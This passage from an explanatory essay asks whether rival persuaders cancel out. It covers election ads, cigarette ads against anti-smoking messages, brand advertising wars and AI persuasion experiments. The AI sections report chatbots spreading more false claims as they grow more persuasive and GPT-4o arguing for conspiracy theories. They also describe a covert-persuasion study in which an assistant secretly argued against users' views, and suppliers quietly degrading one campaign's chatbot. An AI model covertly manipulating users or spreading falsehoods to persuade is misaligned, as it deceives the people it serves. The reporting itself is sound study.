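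Fatigue can also be a harm, even if it changes nobody's vote. The average Senate race in Sides and colleagues' data had about 3,400 ads from the two sides combined over two months. If each ad reached 3% to 4% of the audience, as in the 2012 presidential race, the average person saw between 100 and 140 of them, or roughly an hour of ads at thirty seconds each. That isn't much over two months, but in a presidential year the same person would also have seen ads for several other offices, and heavy viewers would have seen many more.

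### What $12 billion bought

Political advertisers spent a record $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 election cycle, the first time a midterm cycle has cost more than a presidential one, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). The total includes ads outside television and leaves out other campaign costs, such as staff.

Republicans spent $2.95 billion on general-election advertising and Democrats spent $2.59 billion, according to one tracking firm's data reported by Keys (2026) in *Kinetiq*. If a dollar bought the same number of votes for either party, as much as 94% of that money went to ads that offset each other. The true share must be lower, because each party far outspent the other in some races.

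Even ads that cancel out in their effect on votes may teach voters something. Sides and colleagues found that more advertising, counting both sides' ads, made people better able to place candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. For every 1,000 ads in the month before the survey, the share of candidates that people couldn't place fell by about 1.2 percentage points in Senate races and 2.6 points in House races. In presidential races, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This benefit grows with the total number of ads, so an opponent's reply adds to it. However, people who can place a candidate may place her incorrectly, and an attack ad may leave viewers confident in a mistaken view.

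Watching an hour of ads is also a slow way to learn roughly where two candidates stand. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite theoretical work by Prat, who showed in 2002 that banning campaign advertising could leave voters better off even if they were perfectly rational. Without a ban, a candidate in a Senate race with 4,000 ads per side in each market would lose between 1.5 and 2.2 points by stopping their ads while their opponent's continued.

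## Advertising wars between brands, and cigarettes against health warnings

In an election between two parties, one side's gain in vote share is the other's loss. A brand can gain by taking customers from a rival, but also by bringing in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The economist Alfred Marshall distinguished the two about a century ago, as Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2006) recount in a draft of *A Theory of Combative Advertising*. He called advertising *constructive* when it draws people's attention to something they may want to buy, and *combative* when it promotes one seller over another without expanding the market.

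Only combative ads, which take customers from a rival, should cancel. Suppose two coffee brands have 50 customers each. If each brand's ads would take 5 customers from the other, both brands still have 50 after both advertise. If each brand's ads bring in 5 people who used to drink tea, both end up with 55. Each brand has half the coffee market either way, so we can't tell from market shares alone whether the ads cancelled. Ads can also shrink a market. If each brand warns that the other's beans are mouldy, some people may switch to tea, leaving both brands with fewer customers.

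### Cigarette ads and anti-smoking messages

American cigarette brands advertised against each other in the 1960s, and from 1967 they also faced broadcast messages urging people not to smoke. The lawyer John Banzhaf had complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, about a television station that ran five to ten minutes of cigarette ads a day. The FCC's "fairness doctrine" required stations to air opposing views on controversial public issues. On June 2, 1967, the FCC ruled that the doctrine covered cigarette ads because they presented smoking as "a necessary part of a rich full life". That phrase appears in the later court opinion on Justia.

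The FCC denied Banzhaf equal time but told the station to provide "a significant amount of time for the other viewpoint" free each week, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. Baker (2004), in *Smoking*, puts the ratio at one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette ads.

This arrangement lasted less than four years. In July 1969, a spokesman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would agree to end all radio and television ads by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. President Nixon signed a ban in April 1970, and it took effect on January 2, 1971. With no cigarette ads on the air, stations no longer had to give anti-smoking messages free time, and they ran far fewer of them. Stations could air the remaining messages without giving time to opposing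 views, because a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Butzner, upheld an FCC ruling that allowed this.

If the two sides' messages had been cancelling out, removing most of both should have left smoking about the same. Cigarette sales rose after the ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. Hamilton, an economist, concluded in 1972 that the ban hadn't significantly reduced total demand for cigarettes. Bishop and Yoo later reached much the same conclusion with a more complex statistical model, according to *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy*. Hamilton also estimated that the anti-smoking messages had lowered smoking by more than the companies' ads had raised it. He was one of several researchers who questioned whether it was wise to give up those messages in exchange for a ban.

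One anti-smoking message could outweigh three cigarette ads partly because much of the cigarette advertising was combative. An ad for one brand mostly attracted people who already smoked another, while every anti-smoking message pushed in the same direction. Suppose nine-tenths of a cigarette ad's effect is to move smokers between brands. Then 300 ads raise smoking only as much as 30 purely constructive ones would, and they face 100 messages against smoking. The anti-smoking messages may also have been stronger, and strength mattered more than repetition in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

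The causal claims are open to dispute, though. The ban began nationwide on one date, so no Americans without a ban could serve as a comparison. Rising sales don't show that the ban increased smoking, since the population was growing and the companies could move their money to magazines, billboards and promotions. Hamilton also studied eleven countries and found that advertising bans had little effect on demand. But Saffer and Chaloupka, two other economists, later found that limited bans, the kind the United States had, have little or no effect, while bans covering nearly all media do reduce smoking.

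The ban's effect on profits is just as hard to interpret. The companies' ad spending fell sharply in 1971, and economists often use the ban as an example of a law rescuing an industry from its own arms race. No company could safely stop advertising while its rivals continued, but the law stopped them all at once, which would explain why they agreed to it. However, the ban also rid them of the anti-smoking messages, and Baker gives this as one of their reasons for cooperating. Any rise in profits could have come from lower ad spending, the removal of those messages, or weaker competition. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research that linked limits on advertising to more concentrated beer and cigarette markets, and a model in which a ban protects long-established brands from newer ones.

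### Coke and Pepsi at the Super Bowl

Researchers can more easily measure whether rival brands' ads cancel out when some people see more of them than others. The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, allows this comparison because a company that buys a national ad can't choose how many people in each city watch, which depends largely on which teams are playing. When the Green Bay Packers reached the 2011 game after 13 years away, ratings in nearby Milwaukee rose by 14 points. If the ads work, sales of the advertised brands should rise more in Milwaukee than elsewhere.

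Hartmann and Klapper (2018), in *Super Bowl Ads*, used this method to study beer and soft drinks. An early version of the study estimated that Budweiser, which had the exclusive right to advertise beer nationally during the game, earned an extra $96 million from its ads, a return of 172%. Coca-Cola and Pepsi both advertised, and neither made extra profit to cover the cost, according to Stanford News' *Super Bowl ads not profitable for competing brands, Stanford scholar says* (2015).

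The published version gives this result less prominence. It reports that the ads mainly raise sales during later sporting events, such as the college basketball tournament, because viewers associate the brand with watching sport. Two brands can't easily share that association. But INFORMS's *Are Super Bowl ads worth it?* (2018) says that the ads did help to sell Coke after the game, especially among sports fans, and that gains were much larger for a category's only advertiser. The soft drink ads therefore seem to have largely but not completely cancelled out. Beer and soft drinks also differ in other ways, so Budweiser's exclusive deal may not explain the whole gap.

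Neither soft drink company could safely conclude that it should stop advertising. Hartmann and Klapper's data don't show what would happen if one of them stopped, and Hartmann told Stanford News that doing so might give the benefits to its main competitor. If both stopped, a less established brand might take their place.

The result may not carry over to new kinds of product. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all advertised during the February 2026 Super Bowl, according to the Darden School of Business's *From AI to Americana* (2026). Most viewers already know whether they like cola, but an ad for one AI system might persuade someone to try AI for the first time, and that person might then choose a competing system.

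### Most brands get little from their ads

Budweiser's return is far from typical. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the returns for 288 brands and found much smaller effects on sales than earlier research had. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. Only about a third made money on their television advertising overall.

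An arms race doesn't fully explain such poor returns. In the contest model from the first section, each side's last message still brings in as much as it costs, and a side that stopped alone would lose heavily. But if Shapiro and colleagues are right, most brands could make more money by cutting their ads, even if their rivals didn't cut theirs. Perhaps managers overestimate the effects of advertising, or fear being blamed if sales fall after a cut. Advertising could also have benefits that take years to appear and don't show up in sales data.

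Weak ads appear to be common enough that when two rivals' sales don't move, their ads may not be cancelling at all.

### Painkiller ads that attack competitors

Companies can also criticize a rival by name, as American makers of over-the-counter painkillers often did between 2001 and 2005. Anderson's co-author Liaukonyte watched more than 4,000 television ads from those years and recorded which competitors each one mentioned. The six national brands spent about $483 million on ads that mentioned a competitor, two-thirds of it against Tylenol, the market leader. Advil spent $160 million on ads against Tylenol and $92 million on ads that mentioned no competitor.

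Anderson and colleagues then estimated how much the attacks cost their targets. They assumed that a company keeps buying attack ads until the last dollar spent earns back exactly one dollar. Part of that return comes from improving the company's own image, and the rest from damaging the target's. But most customers who leave the target don't go to the attacker, so the target must lose a lot for the attacker to break even. If two brands have the same size and profit margins, and the attacker needs 25 cents from the target's lost business but catches only 15% of that business, the target must lose about $1.67.

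By their estimate, when Advil spent one more dollar attacking Tylenol, Tylenol's profit fell by $1.91 and Advil earned its dollar back. An attack on a market leader also benefits every other brand, although only the attacker pays for it. Bayer gained 9 cents from Advil's dollar, and Advil gained 33 cents when Aleve spent a dollar attacking Tylenol.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the last dollar spent on advertising breaks even. Shapiro and colleagues found that for most brands it doesn't. If painkiller companies were also advertising too much, the last dollar they spent on attacks earned them less than a dollar, and the damage to their targets was probably smaller than Anderson and colleagues estimated.

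They also simulated a ban on attack ads. Total ad spending fell, every brand's profit rose, and prices and market shares barely changed. Tylenol saved more than $2 million a month on advertising and gained almost that much in profit. Advil saved nearly $2 million, but its profit rose by at most about a quarter of that.

Although a single attack does so much damage, banning them all hardly affects sales. Under a ban, Tylenol no longer loses customers because of attacks on itself, but it loses some to rivals whose reputations have also recovered. The attacks therefore largely cancelled out in their effect on sales, but the companies still had to pay for them. These brands spent between 17% and 29% of their revenue on advertising, compared with less than 5% across the pharmaceutical industry.

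### Drug ads that help competitors

In the United States, where companies are allowed to advertise prescription drugs directly to patients, an ad for one drug can instead increase its rivals' sales. A woman who sees an ad for one antidepressant may recognize her symptoms and go to her doctor, who may prescribe a different one.

Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, compared places on either side of television market borders, much as the election studies did. He found that ads for one antidepressant increased demand for its competitors, mainly by bringing new patients into the market. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #23* illustrates this with an ad campaign for Prozac. Before the campaign, 5% of people take Prozac and 15% take other antidepressants. These figures first rise to 9% and 21%, then settle at 7.5% and 22.5%.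 In the long run, 50% more people take antidepressants, and most of the new patients take a competitor's drug. Prozac's share of antidepressant users is still a quarter, so its market share doesn't reflect the increase.

Companies therefore have a reason to advertise less and let their competitors do it. An early draft of Shapiro's study, reported by Chicago Booth Review, estimated that companies running a joint campaign would advertise four times as much, and that prescriptions would rise by 18% and profits by 14%. In an advertising war over a fixed number of customers, companies that cooperated would instead advertise less.

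*Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2015) found that ads for statins, which lower cholesterol, both take sales from rivals and bring in new customers. The study used election campaigns, which leave less room for drug ads on some local stations, to measure these effects. When a company ran 10% more ads, its revenue rose by 0.76%. When its rivals ran 10% more, its revenue fell by 0.55%. If all of them do so at once and the effects simply add, each company loses about three-quarters of its gain and keeps roughly 0.2%. Drugs that weren't advertised also gained about 0.2% when the others ran 10% more ads. The published version of the study attributes this gain mainly to new customers.

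It isn't clear why rivals gained from antidepressant ads and lost from statin ads. Perhaps more people had untreated depression and an ad could prompt them to mention it to a doctor, or statin companies worked harder to distinguish their brands. The same kind of ad can help or hurt a competitor depending on how many potential customers remain outside the market.

### Who pays for an advertising war

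An advertising war that only moves customers between brands costs the companies money, but they may be able to pass the cost on to buyers. Marshall thought combative advertising helped keep prices high. *A Theory of Combative Advertising* (2009) uses a model to show that such advertising can also lower prices, even when the two sides' ads are equally strong.

Imagine buyers spread evenly along a street with a shop at each end. A buyer's position represents her taste, so someone next to the left-hand shop strongly prefers its product, and someone in the middle will buy whichever is cheaper. Ads pull buyers towards the shop that runs them. If both shops advertise equally, the average position stays in the middle, so by that measure the ads cancel. But they can still change how many buyers are near the middle, the ones a shop can win by cutting its price.

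When both shops advertise at the same level k, where 0 is none and 1 is the maximum, they both charge

p = t/(1 + k − 6ak + 6bk²)

Here t is how much buyers mind getting a product that doesn't match their taste, a is how strongly they respond to ads, and b is how quickly extra ads lose their effect. The expression under the line is the density of buyers at the midpoint, compared with 1 when nobody advertises. The more buyers there are at the midpoint, the lower the price. The formula gives these prices for two of the paper's examples:

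| Advertising by each shop (share of maximum) | Price when buyers respond weakly (a = 0.2, b = 0.055) | Price when buyers respond strongly (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 103 | 123 |
| 60% | 100 | 136 |
| 95% | 90 | 128 |

When buyers respond strongly to the ads, many come to strongly favor one shop or the other, and both shops can charge more. When buyers respond weakly, heavy advertising convinces them that both products have merits, and they shop around. Both shops would do best to stop at about 30%, but each can gain by advertising more than the other. If ads cost nothing, the shops end up at about 95%, with prices 10% lower than if neither had advertised. Making ads more expensive can then raise both shops' profits, because they advertise less. By the same reasoning, if AI made ads cheaper, buyers might pay less and companies might earn less.

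Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested whether ads for both sides can make people more indifferent by asking 164 students to divide 100 points between two competing brands before and after watching ads for both. Preferences moved towards an even split for cars and credit cards, less clearly so for toothpaste, and away from an even split for batteries. No group answered twice without seeing ads, but statistical checks suggest that the shifts for cars and credit cards weren't just noise in the students' answers. The students didn't buy anything, so the effect on prices comes from the model.

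Evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen, Joshi and colleagues cite a 1995 review in which 9 of 14 studies found that ads about things other than price make buyers less sensitive to price, which would let companies charge more. But in Anderson and colleagues' simulation, banning attack ads hardly changed the price of painkillers. Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness*, found that antidepressant ads had no effect on prices either. He estimated that 10% more advertising led to $32 million of new prescriptions and prevented absence from work worth about $770 million. That benefit is 24 times the value of the extra prescriptions, which is hard to believe. But he also found no increase in adverse effects, so these ads may well have left patients better off.

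Advertising wars can also damage trust in a whole type of product. Anderson and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of the customers who leave Tylenol go to Advil, Aleve or Bayer. The rest buy another brand, a generic painkiller or nothing. If companies drive customers away by attacking each other, the big brands may lose much of that business altogether.

Cigarette companies seem to have hurt their industry through their own ads long before the anti-smoking messages. Until the mid-1950s, brands competed by claiming to be easier on the throat, with slogans such as "Not a Cough in a Carload". *Regulation* (1986) argues that each company wanted to set its brand apart, but that the ads constantly reminded smokers of their worrying symptoms. The claims could offset each other in market share while the reminders added up. Calfee (1985), a study from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices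 advertising, describes the cancer scare of the 1950s as partly a "self-inflicted injury" to the industry. The commission's guidelines ended the health claims in 1955, which may have spared the companies further harm. Smokers had good reason to lose trust in cigarettes, but people with headaches would gain much less from learning to distrust every painkiller.

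## Experiments in which AI argues for either side

Rival companies usually advertise at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much either one's ads would do alone. AI persuaders are easier to study because researchers can instruct a chatbot to argue for either side, randomly assign each person to one version, and compare opinions before and after the conversation. Large experiments of this kind have measured the effect of unopposed persuasion well, but they nearly always let each person hear only one side.

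### Chatbots for rival candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each person rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where they told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

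Among the Americans, the group that talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than the group that talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots, so a single chatbot moved Canadians and Poles by about 5 points:

| Candidate the chatbot argued for | Shift towards the candidate (points) | Shift when the chatbot avoided facts (points) |
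|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Rival chatbots were about equally persuasive, and they lost at least half of their effect when they argued without facts. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no detectable effect overall, and it moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a weak argument could backfire when it appeared alongside a strong one, but this chatbot backfired with Nawrocki's supporters even though nobody was arguing for the other side.

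News reports differ on which American chatbot was better at moving the other candidate's supporters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the same figure and reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the shift of almost 4 points to Harris voters instead.

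The study's statistical model supports the first version. It implies that the two chatbots' groups differed by about 3.7 points among people who leaned strongly towards Trump (one standard deviation from the average) and 2.1 points among people who leaned equally far towards Harris. Talking to a chatbot they already agreed with had little effect on people's preferences, so most of the difference among Trump supporters must come from the pro-Harris chatbot.

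The chatbots had a much larger effect on a less familiar question, whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Shortly before Massachusetts voted on it, Lin and colleagues assigned 193 people without extreme views to a chatbot that argued for or against. The two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers suggest that more facts made less difference with Trump because Americans had already heard so much about him. Television ads also gain more votes in obscure races.

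### Moving opponents and mobilising supporters

Each American chatbot weakened its opponents' preference for the other candidate and raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters. On a 100-point scale, the increase was 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. The chatbots also had instructions to discourage opponents from voting, but this had no detectable effect.

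Two such chatbots could therefore change voters' preferences, or how eager they are to vote, without changing the result of an election. Suppose Trump supporters start at 90, Harris supporters start at 10, and everyone talks only to the opposing chatbot. Shifts of 3.9 and 1.5 points would move the two camps to about 86 and 11.5, which is about 5 points closer together. If everyone talks only to their own candidate's chatbot instead, preferences barely move, but both camps become more eager to vote.

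Other experiments have also found that AI can bring people's opinions closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that conversations with AI reduced polarization on an issue by 20 percentage points and that the effect lasted a month. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their position against an opposing AI softened their views and felt more favourable towards people who disagreed with them. However, their views on three other issues didn't change, and some of the hostility returned between sessions.

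Campaigns can't count on this, because people who choose their own chatbot may choose one that agrees with them. Disguising an opponent as a friend can also reduce trust in AI. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people trusted AI less after talking to a chatbot whose opinions didn't fit the political group it claimed to belong to.

### More facts, and more false ones

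Factual claims made the Canadian and Polish chatbots persuasive, but some of those claims were wrong. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that chatbots for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than chatbots for left-leaning ones, across countries and AI models. The chatbots for Carney and Poilievre moved people about equally far, so their effects on average opinion could cancel while one side still spread more false beliefs.

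*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that making a chatbot more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. Its experiments covered more than 91,000 conversations, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. According to Science News, chatbots told only to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, while those told to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved them almost 11. But under the second instruction, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. David Rand, who worked on the study, said that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

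When the researchers combined every technique that made the AI more persuasive, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Accuracy also fell, according to Vargiu and Nai.

Two rivals who both use these techniques may gain no advantage over each other. Suppose each campaign's chatbot makes 10 claims per conversation, 8 of them true. Both campaigns then switch to the fact-heavy instruction, and each chatbot makes 30 claims, 18 of them true. If the extra persuasiveness cancels out, a voter who talks to both chatbots ends up with the same view she would have had without the switch, but she hears 24 false claims instead of 4, and 36 true ones instead of 16. The race in Tullock's contest only increased the number of messages, but this one also makes each message less reliable.

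### AI against champion debaters

A campaign without AI could try to keep up by hiring excellent human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several universities, tested how persuasive such people are. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human, and weren't told which. The table shows how much further their views moved than those of people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

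| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Written instructions | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of live practice | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a public persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
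| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their results by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

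AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A platform could therefore impose the same limits to help humans compete with AI.

Those limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This is not conclusive evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because it is a correlation among few groups and the limits also changed other things.

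The study offers several possible explanations, which have different implications for a contest between two AI systems. If people treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, two equally long lists should offset each other. If a long list works because it is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, both systems may find such an argument. The listener would then have to weigh the two according to her own values, much as people did in Sniderman and Theriault's experiments.

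Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These conversations had no opposing persuader that might have pointed out the false claims.

AI was also better than canvassers at getting people to give money. In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

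The effects on opinion lasted longer but shrank a lot. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the same questions again, after a median of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. If two equally strong AI systems argued opposite sides to a voter ten months apart, and neither conversation influenced the other, she would end the second conversation 11 points closer to that system's side than if she had talked to neither. The influence of AI persuaders may therefore depend on how often people talk to them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks moved opinion only about a tenth as far as one open conversation in a survey.

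### A false case against a true one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is as persuasive for a false position as for a true one. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at around 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

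The true side's one advantage was that it produced more large shifts. Among people who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In a debriefing, people who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and they had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the debriefing left belief 3.2 points below its starting point.

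This is good evidence that people can recover from false beliefs they got from an AI. It is weaker evidence about rival persuaders, because the debriefing had advantages a rival wouldn't have. The researchers themselves admitted that the first AI had misled people, the debriefing targeted that AI's specific claims, and the first AI had no chance to reply. An opposing campaign's chatbot could also accuse the first one of lying, but voters would have less reason to believe it.

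Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and it rose more when the AI had been misleading people. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points after the AI argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 points after it argued against the theory. The difference was small, and in the second experiment it could have been due to chance. These figures come from before the debriefing, so they don't show whether people trusted AI less once they learned it had misled them. Lin and colleagues found no difference in trust between people who had talked to rival candidates' chatbots, but that comparison can't show whether both chatbots had changed trust by the same amount.

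Costello and colleagues also told the AI to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. The case for the conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 with the same model in the second experiment. The case against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The share of false claims in the conversations that promoted conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%. The rule weakened the case against the theories much less than the case for them because there was more accurate evidence against them.

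Campaigns could instead respond to a rival's persuasive chatbot by discrediting it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that argued against people's misconceptions reduced their belief in those misconceptions by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The reduction was 0.86 points when people first read a strong warning that the chatbot was politically biased. If two campaigns issued warnings this effective about each other's chatbots, each chatbot would lose about a quarter of its effect. Their effects on average opinion might still cancel, but voters would learn less from whichever chatbot was right.

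### The companies that supply both sides

Even when both sides have the best AI, its suppliers may hold power over the contest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that suppliers could, for instance, decide which positions their models will argue for.

A supplier could favour one campaign without refusing to serve the other. Suppose two campaigns rent the same AI system, but it writes long, quick replies for one and short, slow ones for the other. In the study, that made a difference of about 4 points. The disadvantaged campaign might find it hard to tell whether its chatbot was underperforming or its case was weak. A system could also favour one side without anyone intending it, as the less accurate chatbots for right-leaning candidates suggest.

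How much power this gives suppliers depends on which other systems a campaign could use. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, while the older GPT-4o nearly always complied, even with its safeguards in place. A campaign that one company refuses can go to another, and it loses little if the second company's system is nearly as persuasive. A supplier has much more leverage if its system is far more persuasive than the others, or if all the leading companies refuse to argue for the same positions.

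The same leverage could benefit voters. Audiences in these experiments rarely noticed false claims, so a supplier that made its system accurate for every customer could protect voters better than they could protect themselves. But the supplier would have to judge what is accurate, even where the two campaigns disagree about the facts.

### One listener and two chatbots

Vargiu and Nai caution that real political settings contain many contrasting messages. The obvious way to study this is to have the same people talk to two opposed AI persuaders. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

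The experiment closest to a contest between opposing AI persuaders was *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), with 480 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One AI encouraged people to do something, while a second raised objections and eventually either was persuaded or kept resisting. The second AI was more like a sceptical fellow listener than a rival, since it wasn't trying to win people over to the opposite side. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), equal campaigns cancelled out almost exactly, but the audience was simulated.

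Subtracting one measured effect from the other may not predict what happens when someone talks to both chatbots, because the first conversation may change the effect of the second. In Canada, Poilievre's chatbot moved people 5.2 points and Carney's moved them 4.6, so subtraction predicts that someone who talked to both would end up 0.6 points closer to Poilievre. But in van der Linden and colleagues' experiment, a false message about climate science lowered people's estimates about twice as much when it followed the true one. Subtraction also fails in Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories. It predicts that belief would end up 1.5 points above where it started (13.6 minus 12.1), but after the debriefing it was 5.8 points below.

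Subtracting one side's effect from the other's also assumes that the chatbots would use the same arguments if they had an opponent. A chatbot with an opponent might avoid claims that are easy to refute, or mostly attack the other chatbot. A listener might compare the two cases and reject the weaker one, or hear too many claims to weigh and side with her party. Even a correct estimate of the average effect would not include harms such as polarization and false beliefs.

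For the debaters' ten issues, there is no opposing effect to subtract, because each issue had only one assigned position. The debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, so an AI arguing the other side might have found it harder to persuade people.

A proper test needs four main groups: people who talk to neither chatbot, only the first, only the second, or both. In the last group, half would start with one side and half with the other, and some would see the chatbots answer each other directly. Not counting neutral chats for the first group, 1,000 people per group would require about 4,000 conversations, roughly a fifth as many as in the study with the debaters.

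## AI persuasion in campaigns and everyday use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot that starts arguing straight away. People who use AI at home mostly want help with other things, and a chatbot that keeps bringing up politics may put them off. A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far a chatbot could change the opinions of people who chose their own topics.

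The researchers built an AI assistant much like ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used an ordinary assistant. Another used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The third group used the ordinary assistant and, after the eight weeks, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

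| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for every adult (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that mentioned it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

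The quiet arguments had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign of it building up.

### Why so little of the argument got through

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the second group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. The assistant still brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Most other political topics would have given it fewer chances, because basic income connects naturally to jobs, taxes and bills. Only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration, and 0.04% were about abortion.

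Limited exposure explains only part of the result. If the whole effect came from people who heard the argument at least once, they moved about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth as far as people moved after one open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others but moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about rent is probably much less persuasive than several minutes of fact-filled argument.

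Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had talked to the assistant about money in the previous 24 hours, those who had heard the argument moved an estimated 0.14 standard deviations. That comparison isn't randomized, though, since people chose when to have those conversations.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully than this one did. But even these restrained instructions made users slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't trust it less or use it less during the experiment, but they were paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Unpaid users could easily switch to a competitor.

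### Rival assistants with different users

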